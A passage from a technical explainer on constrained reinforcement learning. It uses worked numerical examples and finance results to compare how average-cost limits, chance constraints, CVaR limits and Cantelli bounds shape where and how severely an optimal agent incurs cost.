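Banning randomness doesn't necessarily prevent the pattern of one reckless episode in four, either. Ross shows that a non-random, round-robin type of policy is optimal for a single limit on long-run average cost. In the example, the agent could work carefully three times, then recklessly once, and repeat. The agent can also use variation in its environment in place of a coin toss. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, give a new proof that deterministic policies can match every randomized one in "atomless" models, in which no single state has a positive probability of occurring. For instance, an agent that reads the temperature to six decimal places could work recklessly whenever the last two digits are below 25. A ban on randomness leaves part of the limit unused only if it also stops the agent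 from varying its behaviour with the date, the order number or anything else it observes.

The timing of the toss matters a great deal to the people affected, although the expected cost is the same. Sun and Pappas note that one randomization at the start is enough for an optimal policy in a system that runs indefinitely. Suppose a company launches 1,000 copies of the agent in the example and tosses the coin once for each. About 250 copies then work recklessly in every episode, and the others never do. The expected cost per episode is still 25, but an inspector who watched one copy for a year would find an average cost of 0 or 100. If each copy instead tosses a coin before every episode, its average approaches 25 over time.

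An inspector may also want to know which deterministic policies make up a randomized one. *Splitting Randomized Stationary Policies in Total Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives an efficient algorithm for finding them when there are finitely many states and actions. The algorithm lists the deterministic policies and their weights, ordered so that each policy differs from the next in exactly one state. The inspector can then easily see which decision separates an agent's low-cost episodes from its high-cost ones.

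### Spread and concentration

Very different patterns of harm can have the same average cost. An agent averages 25 if every episode costs 25, and also if one in a hundred costs 2,500 and the rest cost nothing. *SteinGate* (2026), which presents a method for controlling rare high costs, goes beyond expected cost because a policy can meet the limit by balancing rare catastrophes against many safe runs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, look for this problem in trained agents.

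The limit does restrict how often high costs occur. Because costs are never negative, the share of episodes that cost x or more can't exceed 25/x, by Markov's inequality. If more than a quarter of episodes cost 100 or more, those episodes alone would push the average above 25. The best policy in the example reaches this maximum exactly. But the inequality allows a cost of any size if it is rare enough, and it barely restricts how often costs just above 25 occur. An agent can meet the limit with a cost of 26 in 96% of episodes and 0 in the rest, which averages 24.96.

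A guarantee that mentions a probability may still be about the average cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability over the randomness of the learning process, every policy the method tries has an *expected* cost within the budget. Its appendix states that single episodes may exceed the budget. Anyone who reads "safe with 99% probability" in a product description should check what the 99% refers to.

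An average limit lets the agent concentrate its violations in some episodes, but whether it gains by doing so depends on how reward grows with cost. Suppose the example also included a fifth way of working, steady, which costs 25 in every episode. Mixing careful and reckless work has the same average cost and earns 17.5 on average. If steady earns 18, the agent always chooses it, and every episode costs exactly 25. If steady earns 17, the agent never chooses it. If steady earns 17.5, the two options tie, and the objective gives the agent no reason to prefer the even spread.

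The same comparison works for an agent that can set its cost per episode anywhere from 0 to 100. Suppose the reward is 10 at a cost of 0 and 40 at a cost of 100, as for careful and reckless work. If the reward in between is 10 + 3 × √cost, each extra unit of cost adds less reward than the one before, and the agent does best with a cost of 25 in every episode, for a reward of 25. If the reward is 10 + 0.003 × cost², each extra unit adds more than the one before. A cost of 25 in every episode then gives a reward of only about 11.9, so the agent again does best by alternating between 0 and 100.

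In real tasks, an agent may use its limit on a few serious violations or on many minor ones. A driver gains almost nothing by stopping a metre past a red light and perhaps a full minute by running it, so an agent with a limited allowance for such violations would save it for running lights. With speeding, each additional kilometre per hour saves less time than the last, so if the cost rises in proportion to the excess speed, the agent does better to drive slightly too fast on every trip. Someone who sets an average limit should therefore compare the gain per unit of cost from the most serious violation available with the gain from minor ones. If the serious violation gains more, the agent will probably concentrate the allowed cost in a few serious violations.

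### Easy and crowded episodes

The agent can also concentrate cost on particular places or groups of people. Suppose half of all episodes are easy and half are crowded, and the agent can tell which kind it faces. In either kind, it can take a risk that has a cost of 50. The risk adds 5 to the reward in an easy episode and 40 in a crowded one. The limit on average cost is still 25.

Taking the risk adds 0.1 of reward per unit of cost in easy episodes and 0.8 in crowded ones, so the agent takes it in every crowded episode and in no easy one. The average gain is 0.5 × 40 = 20, and the average cost is 0.5 × 50 = 25, which uses the whole budget. If the crowded episodes all happen in one district, its residents bear all of the cost, at twice the budget in every episode, while the overall average stays within the limit. The agent doesn't need randomness here because the budget exactly covers the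 crowded episodes. With a budget of 20 it would take the risk in 80% of crowded episodes, and with a budget of 30 it would also take it in 20% of easy ones.

A separate limit of 25 for each kind of episode prevents this. The agent then takes the risk in half of the episodes of each kind, and its average gain falls from 20 to 11.25. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) sets a limit for every starting state from which some policy can meet it. Each of these limits still applies to an average, so single episodes can exceed it. In the example, half of the crowded episodes have a cost of 50 and the rest have a cost of zero.

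An overall average also depends on the mix of episodes, which the agent may not control. If crowded episodes grow from 50% to 80% of the total, a policy that takes the risk in all of them has an average cost of 40, although its behaviour is unchanged. The blog post on the reward hypothesis has a small example of this dependence, given here with its numbers shifted so that no cost is negative. Episodes that start on the right earn 1 at no cost, and the agent has no choice to make. In episodes that start on the left, the agent can stay, which earns 0 and costs 1, or move, which earns 1 and costs 2. The average cost can be at most 1. If half of all episodes start on the left, the agent can move every time. If three quarters do, it can move in only a third of them, and if all do, it can never move. In an ordinary Markov decision process, one policy is best whatever the mix of starting states,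 but under an average limit, the best policy on the left depends on what share of episodes start on the right.

### When an average limit is the right one

For some costs, none of this is a problem. If the 50 units in the last example are litres of fuel, an agent that saves all its fuel for the episodes where it achieves most is managing it well, and separate limits would only reduce its reward. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2020) gives fuel consumption as an example of a constraint on a self-driving car, and goods delivery and customer service as tasks that repeat in the way the model assumes. Jiang and Ye mention resource allocation and revenue management. It also makes little difference which slots use up the transmission budget in the sensor network.

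One way to test whether an average limit suits a cost is to ask whether the person responsible for it would accept one episode at 100 and three at 0 instead of four at 25. The answer is usually yes for money from a single account, but no for collisions, because three safe trips don't undo a serious crash. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes collision avoidance for self-driving cars as a constraint that is neither cumulative nor probabilistic, since breaking it is an irreversible failure. A language model's harmless answers don't cancel a harmful one either, but an average limit lets them offset it.

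Even costs in money pass the test only if there are enough episodes and the agent can't run out of money along the way. Under the best policy in the example, the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of about 43. If the agent tosses its coin separately for each episode, the average cost will typically be within about 4 of the budget over 100 episodes, and within about 0.4 over 10,000. A business that handles ten jobs a year can't count on its average being that close. A business with $60 in the bank can't pay for its first $100 job, even if many free jobs would have followed.

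If the cost understates how bad severe episodes are, the designer can change it before averaging. *SteinGate* applies a function to each episode's total cost and limits the expected value of the result. Squaring is a simple choice. In the example, the squared costs are 0, 400, 10,000 and 160,000, and the budget becomes 25² = 625. Brisk work now gives the most reward per unit of cost, and the best policy is brisk in almost every episode and reckless in about one in 43, with an expected reward of 14.6. The agent still uses the last of its budget on rare reckless episodes because the limit applies to the average squared cost.

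## Limiting the probability of a violation

A limit on the average cost can still allow one reckless episode in four. A chance constraint, P(C > d) ≤ δ, instead limits how often the cost C exceeds the budget d. With d = 25 and δ = 0.1, at most 10% of episodes may cost more than 25. In finance, the Value at Risk is the smallest amount that a loss exceeds with probability at most δ, so the chance constraint is the same as keeping the cost's Value at Risk at or below d.

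Abraham Charnes and William Cooper developed the idea in the late 1950s in stochastic programming, the branch of optimization that deals with uncertain data. One early problem was how much heating oil a refinery should produce for a winter of unknown severity. Meeting demand in every possible winter would take enormous stocks, so the planner instead requires the refinery to meet demand with high probability.

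### The example at a limit of 10%

In the example with four ways of working, only reckless and extreme work exceed the budget of 25. If the agent may exceed the budget in at most 10% of episodes, its best policy is to do extreme work in 10% of episodes and brisk work in the other 90%.

| | Average cost at most 25 | Cost above 25 in at most 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | Careful 75%, reckless 25% | Brisk 90%, extreme 10% |
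| Expected reward | 17.5 | 18.6 |
| Episodes above 25 | 25% | 10% |
| Average cost | 25 | 58 |
| Average cost of the worst tenth | 100 | 400 |

No policy within the limit can average more than 14 + 46 × 0.1 = 18.6, because an episode within the budget earns at most 14, any other episode earns at most 60, and the probability of exceeding the budget is at most 0.1. Each extra percentage point of allowed probability would raise this maximum by 0.46.

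A violation costing 101 and one costing 400 count equally toward this limit, so the agent chooses whichever earns most, which in this table is the most severe one. If extreme work earned only 39, the agent would choose reckless work. Differences in cost below the budget also don't affect the limit, so brisk work, which was useless under the average limit, now fills 90% of the episodes. If another way of working cost exactly 25 and earned 15, the agent would choose that instead.

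Tightening the limit changes how often violations happen, but not how bad they are. At δ = 0.01 the agent does extreme work in 1% of episodes, and its average cost falls to 23.8. Lowering the budget to 19 while leaving δ at 0.1 rules out brisk work, so the agent works carefully in 90% of episodes and still does extreme work in the other 10%.

### An investor under the same limit

A well-known result in finance shows the same pattern in a much more general setting. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) studies an investor who trades a safe bond and risky stocks until a fixed date. The investor maximizes the expected utility of final wealth, and each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The probability that final wealth falls below a given floor must be at most δ. At δ = 1 this limit has no effect, and at δ = 0 the investor must reach the floor in every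 case, which is known as portfolio insurance.

Basak and Shapiro assume a complete market, in which the investor can in effect buy a claim that pays a dollar in one state of the world and nothing in the others. Claims on bad states are expensive relative to their probability, because a dollar is worth more when everyone is poorer. The trading problem then reduces to choosing how much wealth to buy for each state.

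The optimal solution has three regions:

- In good states, the investor follows the same rule as an investor with no limit, and buys wealth until the last dollar's utility matches its price.
- In middling states, the investor buys exactly enough to reach the floor.
- In the worst states, which have a total probability of exactly δ, the investor goes back to the unconstrained rule and ends below the floor.

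In an example with invented numbers, an investor with $100 and logarithmic utility faces a good state (probability 60%), a middling state (30%) and a bad state (10%). A claim to one dollar in the good state costs $0.48, one in the middling state costs $0.36 and one in the bad state costs $0.16. The floor is $90.

| Limit | Good state | Middling state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $125.0 | $83.3 | $62.5 |
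| Below $90 with probability at most 10% | $120.7 | $90.0 | $60.4 |
| Never below $90 | $110.8 | $90.0 | $90.0 |

The limit leaves the investor with less in the bad state, because the money to raise the middling state from $83.3 to $90 comes out of the other two states. Leaving the bad state below the floor is the cheapest way to comply. A dollar there costs $0.16, against $0.12 for a dollar in an equally likely third of the middling state, and the bad state would need more dollars to reach the floor. Which states end up uninsured depends only on δ and the prices, not on the investor's tastes or initial wealth.

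Basak and Shapiro prove that this is general. The limit makes losses less frequent, but in the worst states an investor with the limit loses more than one without it. For a standard family of utility functions and steady market conditions, they also prove that the expected size of the large losses is at least as great as without the limit. In their numerical cases, losses in the worst states were only 1% to 10% larger than with no limit.

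As the market approaches the boundary of the worst states before the final date, the investor puts a larger share of wealth into stocks than an unconstrained investor would, because a rise in stocks could still bring wealth back to the floor. Once the market is far beyond the boundary, that gamble is no longer worth taking, and the investor returns to the unconstrained strategy.

### Limiting expected losses, and later replies

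Basak and Shapiro attribute the problem to limiting the probability of a loss regardless of its size, and they propose limiting expected losses instead. Their constraint caps the average shortfall below the floor, weighted by state prices. An investor under this constraint still ends below the floor in the worst states. Compared with an unconstrained investor, though, this investor has more wealth in those states and never holds a larger share in stocks.

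To compare the two limits, they calculated losses in the worst states. One case was an investor with logarithmic utility, a three-month horizon, an allowed probability of 5% and expected losses capped at 1% of initial wealth. This investor's losses were 1.9 times as large under the probability limit as under the expected-loss limit. Across all their cases, the ratio ranged from about 1 to 16. It was high for long horizons, tight caps on expected losses and investors with little aversion to risk.

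The agent in the example responds in the same way. Suppose its average excess over the budget of 25 may be at most 7.5. Reckless work exceeds the budget by 75 and earns 26 more than brisk work, or 0.35 per unit of excess. Extreme work exceeds it by 375 and earns 46 more, or 0.12 per unit. The agent therefore does reckless work in 10% of episodes and brisk work in the rest, for an average reward of 16.6. It exceeds the budget as often as before, but by 75 each time instead of 375.

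Later work has questioned how far the criticism applies to real trading. *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* points out that the earlier models check the limit only once, at a final date, whereas trading firms reassess it continually. In a model with continual reassessment, the trader's risk exposure is always lower than that of a trader with no limit, and extreme losses are less likely. The trader must meet the limit at every moment, so they can't give up on it and ignore it for the rest of the period. This is the most serious objection to Basak and Shapiro's result, but the result still applies to a limit checked once at the end of each episode, which is how most reinforcement learning research writes a chance constraint.

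*Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* adds sudden jumps to Basak and Shapiro's smoothly moving prices. Jumps push the investor towards portfolio insurance, which reduces the problem, but an investor who underestimates the jumps breaks the limit.

Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg (2002), in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, model a whole market in which some investors have such a limit. In most cases, the limit reduces volatility and makes severe losses less likely. In very bad states, though, the limited investors start gambling, and extreme losses can become more likely, particularly when the allowed probability of violation is high. They compare these investors to loss-averse people, who avoid small losses but take risks to recover once they fall behind.

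Adding a second rule doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The Basel framework, the international rules for large banks, combined Value at Risk with stress tests, which estimate what a portfolio would have lost in past crises. Alexander, Baptista and Yan (2012), in *Bank regulation and stability*, tested this combination on a choice among Treasury bills, bonds and six share portfolios, with the 1987 stock market crash and the September 2001 attacks as the stress tests. Using both rules worked better than using either alone, but still allowed portfolios with a substantial risk of extreme loss. The stress tests were less effective than the Value at Risk limit. A stress test covers only the chosen crises, and a portfolio that does well in those can do badly in others.

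Much also depends on the optimizer's objective. *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk- and Expected Shortfall-based risk measures* (2020) studies a company that values only the surplus left after it meets its obligations. The limit makes a complete default less likely, but the company still ends with nothing in the worst states, as it would without the limit.

### Remembering the cost so far

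An average limit penalizes every unit of cost at the same rate λ, however much cost the episode has already accumulated. With a chance constraint, only the unit that takes the total past d is penalized, so the agent needs to know how close its total is to d.

Suppose each episode consists of two jobs, and the agent chooses one of the four ways of working for each. The total cost may exceed 25 in at most 10% of episodes. One brisk job and one careful job cost 20 in total, but two brisk jobs cost 40. The best policy does extreme work on the first job in 10% of episodes and careful work in the others. After a careful first job, the agent does brisk work. After an extreme first job, it does extreme work again, because the episode's cost already exceeds 25 and going further over doesn't increase the number of episodes that violate the limit. The expected reward is 0.9 × 24 + 0.1 × 120 = 33.6,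 and the average cost is 98.

An agent that can't recall the first job can earn a reward of only about 29. One way to earn this is to treat the first job in the same way and always do the second briskly, which has an average cost of 60. Both agents break the budget in 10% of episodes, so better memory raises the reward by 4.6 and the average cost by 38 without changing the violation rate an inspector would check.

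*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) handles memory by adding the remaining budget to what the policy can observe. Its software keeps a table of the probability that the budget runs out before the end, with an entry for each state, remaining budget and step. It fills in the table backwards from the last step, where the entry is 1 if the agent has overspent and 0 otherwise. Each earlier entry is the average of the entries the agent might reach next, after subtracting the cost of the chosen action from the budget. To keep the table finite, the software rounds the starting budget down and every cost up, so rounding errors can only raise the estimated probability of a violation.

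Once the budget has run out, this table replaces the remaining budget with a single failure value, −1, so an episode that has overspent by 1 and one that has overspent by 1,000 share the same entry. This loses no information relevant to the limit, which doesn't depend on the size of a breach, so the agent has no reason to hold back after one. Basak and Shapiro's investor still does, because every further loss reduces the investor's utility. A reinforcement learning agent's reward usually includes no such penalty.

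An inspector should therefore look at what an agent does after it exceeds its budget, as well as how often it exceeds it. One remedy is to add a limit on the average cost, which penalizes every unit of cost before and after a breach. In the original one-job example, adding an average-cost limit of 25 to the 10% limit eliminates extreme work. The agent works recklessly in 10% of episodes, briskly in 75% and carefully in 15%, and the expected reward falls from 18.6 to 16. Another remedy is to block further cost once the budget is used up.

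### Tossing a coin between two actions

In the one-job example, a chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on an average. If the designer scores every episode above 25 as 1 and every other episode as 0, the average score is the probability of a violation. The best policy therefore mixes at most two deterministic policies, as it does under any single average limit.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove a similar result for many states and continuous actions. At every step that starts in a safe state, their limit requires the agent to stay in the safe region for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. Under mild conditions, there is an optimal policy that tosses a biased coin in each state to choose between two actions. The geometry is the same as under an average limit, with each action's probability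 of staying safe in place of its cost. When δ = 0, one action per state is enough. Because the limit applies only from safe states, it does not restrict an agent that has left the safe region until the agent returns.

In one test, a point has to travel to a goal on the far side of some dangerous regions while disturbances push it off course. If the allowed probability of a violation is 17%, the best deterministic policy always takes a detour, because going through the middle every time would be too risky. The coin-tossing policy sometimes goes through the middle and otherwise takes a safer detour. Both policies violate the constraint in 17% of trips, but the coin-tossing policy has an average reward of 1.83, against 0.87 for the deterministic one. The advantage disappears when the allowed probability reaches about 22%, because the deterministic policy can then go through the middle every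 time.

Shen and colleagues build such a policy by training several ordinary policies under different limits, then using a linear program to choose which two to mix and with what weights. On a simulated robot navigation task, mixing raised the reward only over the range of limits where each further loosening added more reward than the last. The same condition determined whether the agent concentrated its violations under an average limit. Because a trained coin-tossing policy consists of a cautious policy and a risky one, an inspector should test each separately.

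### Training on a yes/no signal

The simplest way to train an agent under a chance constraint is to treat it as a limit on an average, giving each episode a cost of 1 if its total cost exceeds d and 0 otherwise. This signal is exact, but it arrives only once per episode and is nearly always 0 when the limit is strict. If violations happen in 2% of episodes, a batch of 1,000 contains about 20 of them, and the estimated probability has a standard error of about 22% of its value. At 0.1%, the standard error is as large as the probability itself. The agent also has to work out which of hundreds of actions caused a violation.

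In *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Paternain (2024) find that the training signal points in the right direction on average but is so noisy that long tasks can become unsolvable. Their limit requires the agent to stay in a safe region for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ, and the penalty for unsafe behavior changes after every episode. With δ = 0.1, each safe episode lowers the penalty by 0.1 of a fixed step, and each unsafe one raises it by 0.9 of that step. The penalty stays level on average when one episode in ten is unsafe, so training pushes the agent to use the whole limit.

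A less noisy substitute is to keep the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ. This guarantees the original limit, because the probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of them, but it is much stricter. If a typical violation lasts 20 steps, a limit of 0.1 expected unsafe steps allows a violation in only 0.5% of episodes instead of 10%. Chen and Paternain propose a compromise that checks whether the agent stayed safe throughout each window of several steps. Longer windows bring the limit closer to the original but make the signal noisier. They report that this balances reward and safety better than either extreme on six simulated tasks with a ball and a car.

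A limit on the average cost can also stand in for a chance constraint, because by Markov's inequality an average of at most δ × d is enough to satisfy it. In the example, the limit is 2.5, and the best policy under it works recklessly in 2.5% of episodes and carefully in the rest. Its reward is 10.75, compared with 18.6 under the chance constraint itself.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management*, use a tightened limit on average cost to control heating, batteries and car charging in a house. They subtract from the budget an offset that includes half the range of possible costs divided by √δ. Their proof is sound, but the offset is very large. In the example it is 200/√0.1, or about 632, so the average cost would have to be negative. When δ is 0.25 or less, only a policy that could never exceed the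 budget can satisfy the condition. In practice, their software instead estimates the spread of costs from experience. This makes the limit usable, but the estimate has weaker support than the full range used in the proof.

In a simulated year in Wellington, New Zealand, their controller met the car's charging target every day and satisfied both chance constraints. It cost 8.6% less to run than a controller with fixed rules and had 69% fewer hours of uncomfortable temperatures. A separate guard corrected its actions at every step, so the tightened limit alone doesn't account for these results.

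### A bound from the mean and the variance

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, replace the yes/no signal with the mean and variance of the cost. They use Cantelli's inequality. If C has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then for any positive number k

P(C − μ ≥ k) ≤ σ²/(σ² + k²).

The formula follows from Markov's inequality. For any t ≥ 0, if C − μ is at least k, then (C − μ + t)² is at least (k + t)². The average of (C − μ + t)² is σ² + t², so the probability that C − μ is at least k is at most (σ² + t²)/(k + t)². This bound is smallest at t = σ²/k, where it equals the formula.

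Setting k = d − μ gives a bound on the probability that the cost exceeds the budget. The bound is at most δ when

(1/δ − 1) × σ² ≤ (d − μ)²,

provided that μ is below d. Taking square roots, the budget must lie at least √(1/δ − 1) standard deviations above the mean. That is 3 standard deviations for δ = 0.1 and 7 for δ = 0.02. No bound that uses only the mean and the variance can be tighter.

The inequality has to hold for every distribution, so it is conservative. In the example with δ = 0.1, the best policy under the Cantelli condition does brisk work almost every time and reckless work in about one episode in 2,300. Its expected reward is 14.01, 4.6 less than the chance constraint allows. But the size of a violation now matters, because large violations increase the variance much more than small ones, so the best policy no longer includes extreme work.

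An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm needs a cost for each step, but the variance depends on the square of the total cost. Tangri and Calliess solve this by recording the cost so far. If that cost is y and the next step costs c, the square of the total rises by c² + 2yc. For example, a cost of 3 adds 9, and a cost of 4 after it adds 16 + 24, for a total of 49, or 7². The agent observes y as part of the state, so the method needs the same memory as an exact solution. Training changes the policy in small updates. When no small update can satisfy the limit, training first moves towards lower cost and later resumes maximizing reward.

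The main advantage of the Cantelli estimate is that it uses more of the data. In a batch of N episodes, only the violations contribute to the yes/no signal, and only the worst share δ contributes to the estimate of that share's average cost. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.02, that share is 20 episodes. The Cantelli estimate uses the mean and the variance, to which every episode with any cost contributes. Tangri and Calliess prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the relative variance of the first two estimates grows without bound as the limit becomes stricter, while that of the Cantelli estimate doesn't. The advantage requires a cost that most episodes incur, such as energy use. If the cost is a collision and 99 episodes in 100 have none, the mean and the variance also depend on a few episodes.

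They tested the method on three simulated tasks: a four-legged robot with a limited battery (EcoAnt), a robot that travels to a target past hazards (PointGoal), and a walk across a small frozen lake with icy tiles (IcyLake). The constraint allowed the cost to exceed the budget in at most 2% of episodes. They trained each method 30 times on each task. The table gives the average share of episodes above the budget in the second half of training, with the percentage of training runs that stayed within the 2% limit in brackets.

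| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantelli bound | 0.2% (100%) | 1.1% (87%) | 1.6% (87%) |
| Limit on the average of the worst 2% | 3.8% (0%) | 1.5% (87%) | 2.0% (53%) |
| Yes/no signal | 3.0% (0%) | 6.0% (0%) | 4.1% (7%) |
| No limit | 69.4% (0%) | 51.2% (0%) | 30.8% (0%) |

The Cantelli method was the most reliable overall, though on PointGoal it only tied with the limit on the worst 2%. It had the lowest reward of these four methods on every task. On EcoAnt it earned 81, compared with 203 for the yes/no signal and 1,321 with no limit. The comparison with the yes/no signal is not entirely fair, because that agent was breaking the limit.

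The Cantelli bound didn't certify the runs on EcoAnt and PointGoal. At δ = 0.02 it requires the budget to be at least 7 standard deviations above the mean, but the typical gap was 6.1 on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. Those gaps guarantee only that the violation rate stays below about 2.6% and 3.8%, respectively. The measured rates were lower because the distributions were less extreme than the worst case the bound covers.

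Assuming normally distributed costs would have been far worse. A normal distribution with the same means and standard deviations predicts violations in about one episode in a billion on EcoAnt and one in ten million on PointGoal. The measured rates were about 2 million times higher on EcoAnt and 30,000 times higher on PointGoal. A claim that an agent is "six standard deviations" from its limit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what distribution it assumes.

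### How much data a guarantee needs

Lu and Yi show that, for one class of problems, learning under a chance constraint has a data requirement no worse than the usual one. The task appears much harder than learning under an average limit, because the set of feasible policies can be nonconvex and disconnected, and checking each policy separately would take a great deal of data. Their method samples the outcomes of every action in every state, builds a range of plausible probabilities for each outcome, and fills in the table of violation probabilities using the most pessimistic values in those ranges. If the true probabilities lie in the ranges, the table overestimates the risk of every policy, including the one the software eventually chooses, so the same data certify all the policies.

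With S states, A actions and a discount factor γ, the number of samples needed is, up to logarithmic factors, proportional to

S × A × (1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)).

Here ε is the acceptable loss of reward, and ρ is a safety margin in the violation probability. For example, with δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the method is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best policy whose violation probability is at most 9% under the rounded count. Halving the margin quadruples the second term. Lu and Yi also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

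The guarantee covers only deterministic policies, which excludes randomized policies that can earn more reward. It also assumes that each action has few possible outcomes and that a solver can find the best certified policy, which may be very hard to compute. These conditions rule out direct use on a robot or a language model.

For randomized policies, Lu and Yi give a second method that needs no estimate of the transition probabilities. It trains a policy and then tests it on fresh episodes, accepting it only if the measured violation rate is at least ρ/2 below the limit. Otherwise, it reports the case as unresolved. With a single limit and 95% confidence, the test takes about 74,000 episodes for ρ = 0.01 and about 3,000 for ρ = 0.05. The training has a weaker guarantee, since it may stop at a policy that small changes can't improve but that is still far from the best.

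They also tested the first method on a simulated power grid, where an agent charges and discharges a battery while avoiding overloaded lines. The total overload could exceed its budget in at most 15% of episodes. With 5,000 samples for each state and action, the method found the best deterministic policy in all 60 trials, with a return of 4.464. An agent trained under the stand-in average limit, δ × d, found no policy it could certify with 10,000 samples or fewer, and its return could not exceed 4.455 even with perfect knowledge of the grid. The returns differ by only 0.2%, so the main benefit of the exact limit on this task was needing much less data.

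## Limiting the average of the worst outcomes

A chance constraint limits how often an episode goes over budget but not by how much, so the agent in the example did extreme work in the 10% of episodes where it was allowed to go over. A limit on Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst share α of episodes, restricts both how often episodes go over budget and by how much. With α = 0.1 and d = 25, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes can be at most 25. CVaR is also called expected shortfall in finance.

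### Calculating CVaR

Suppose the agent works briskly in 95% of episodes and recklessly in 5%. The worst tenth then contains all the reckless episodes, at 100 each, and an equal number of brisk ones, at 20 each. Their average, the CVaR, is 60.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a method that rests on this formula:

CVaR_α(C) = the minimum over η of [η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / α]

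Here η is a trial threshold, and max(C − η, 0) is an episode's excess over it. For the policy above, some values of η give:

| η | Average excess over η | η + average excess / 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 240 |
| 20 | 4 | 60 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 75 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

Raising η by 1 adds 1 to the first term and lowers the second by P(C > η)/α, because it takes 1 off the excess of every episode above η. The total therefore falls as long as P(C > η) is greater than α, and it reaches its minimum when η equals the Value at Risk, which is 20 here. The minimum total is the average cost of the worst share α of episodes.

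Some papers, including *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, also write CVaR as the average cost of the episodes at or above the Value at Risk. This is correct when costs vary continuously but fails when many episodes have exactly the same cost. In this case every episode costs at least 20, so the formula averages all of them and gives 24, and a policy with a CVaR of 60 would pass a limit of 25. Averaging only the episodes strictly above 20 gives 100, which is too high. The correct value is a weighted average of 20 and 100 because, as the talk abstract *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* explains, CVaR splits the probability at the Value at Risk and counts only part of it. Rockafellar and Uryasev worked out the theory for such cases in a second paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

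### How it compares with a chance constraint

Any policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets the chance constraint at the same level. If at least a tenth of all episodes had costs above 25, every episode in the worst tenth would too, and their average would be above 25. So under the CVaR limit, fewer than 10% of episodes can have costs above 25. However, a policy can meet the chance constraint and still break the CVaR limit. For example, brisk work in 90% of episodes and extreme work in 10% meets the chance constraint but has a CVaR of 400.

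A CVaR limit allows fewer violations the larger they are. Since costs are never negative, at most a share αd/x of episodes can cost x or more. That is 9.6% for a cost of 26, 2.5% for 100 and 0.6% for 400. Under a limit on the average cost, the maximum share is d/x, which is ten times as high.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* contains a sharper estimate for costs whose tail has a standard shape. If the excess over the Value at Risk follows an exponential distribution, a CVaR limit holds violations to at most α/e, or 3.7% for α = 0.1. Heavier tails give lower figures, such as 2.5% for one that is heavy enough to have infinite variance, because the violations that do occur are larger. (The theorem there switches the meaning of its symbol for α, so anyone who inserts 0.1 directly gets a bound of about 33%.)

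Tangri and Calliess show that their Cantelli condition is even stricter, because any policy that meets it also meets the CVaR limit. In the example, the best reward is 14.01 under the Cantelli condition, 14.16 under the CVaR limit and 18.6 under the chance constraint.

CVaR limits are also easier to divide among agents that share a budget than limits on the probability of a high cost. Suppose two independent agents each have a cost of 100 in 8% of episodes and no cost in the rest. Each exceeds 25 in fewer than 10% of episodes, but their combined cost exceeds 25 in about 15%. CVaR is "coherent", which means, among other things, that the CVaR of a sum never exceeds the sum of the CVaRs. If each agent keeps its CVaR at or below 12.5, their combined CVaR can't exceed 25, even if their bad episodes always coincide.

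### The example at a limit of 25

The best policy under the CVaR limit is to work recklessly in one episode out of 160 and briskly in all the others. If the agent always works briskly, its CVaR is 20, which is 5 below the limit. Each percentage point of reckless episodes adds 80 × 0.01/0.1 = 8 to the CVaR, so the limit allows reckless work in 0.625% of episodes. The expected reward is 14 + 26 × 0.00625 ≈ 14.16, and the average cost is 20.5.

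Extreme work is a poor use of the slack because the constraint now accounts for severity. A reckless episode earns 26 more reward than a brisk one and adds 80 units of excess over 20, or 0.325 reward per unit. An extreme episode earns 46 more than a brisk one but adds 380 units, or 0.12 per unit. The constraint would allow an extreme episode only once in 760, for an average reward of 14.06.

The agent still ends exactly on the boundary. This holds generally when the best unconstrained policies break the limit and costs are bounded. As in the proof for average limits, an agent below the limit can earn more reward by following the best unconstrained policy in a small share w of its episodes. The CVaR rises by at most w times the highest possible cost, divided by α, so a small enough w keeps the mixture within the limit.

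Raising d from 25 to 26 adds 0.0325 to the best reward under the CVaR limit, compared with 0.3 under a limit on the average cost. An agent under the CVaR limit therefore gains less from a flaw in how its cost is counted.

### Fixing the threshold before training

In the example, no value of λ leads to the best policy when an agent is trained on its reward minus λ times the CVaR. The CVaR of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the separate CVaRs, and it can be far higher. Careful work has a CVaR of 0 and reckless work a CVaR of 100, but a policy that works recklessly in a quarter of episodes and carefully in the rest has a CVaR of 100, while the weighted average is 25. A penalty on CVaR therefore favours policies that don't mix. As λ rises, the highest-scoring policy switches from always extreme to always reckless at 0.067, then to always careful at 0.3. The best policy, brisk work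 with a rare reckless episode, never has the highest score.

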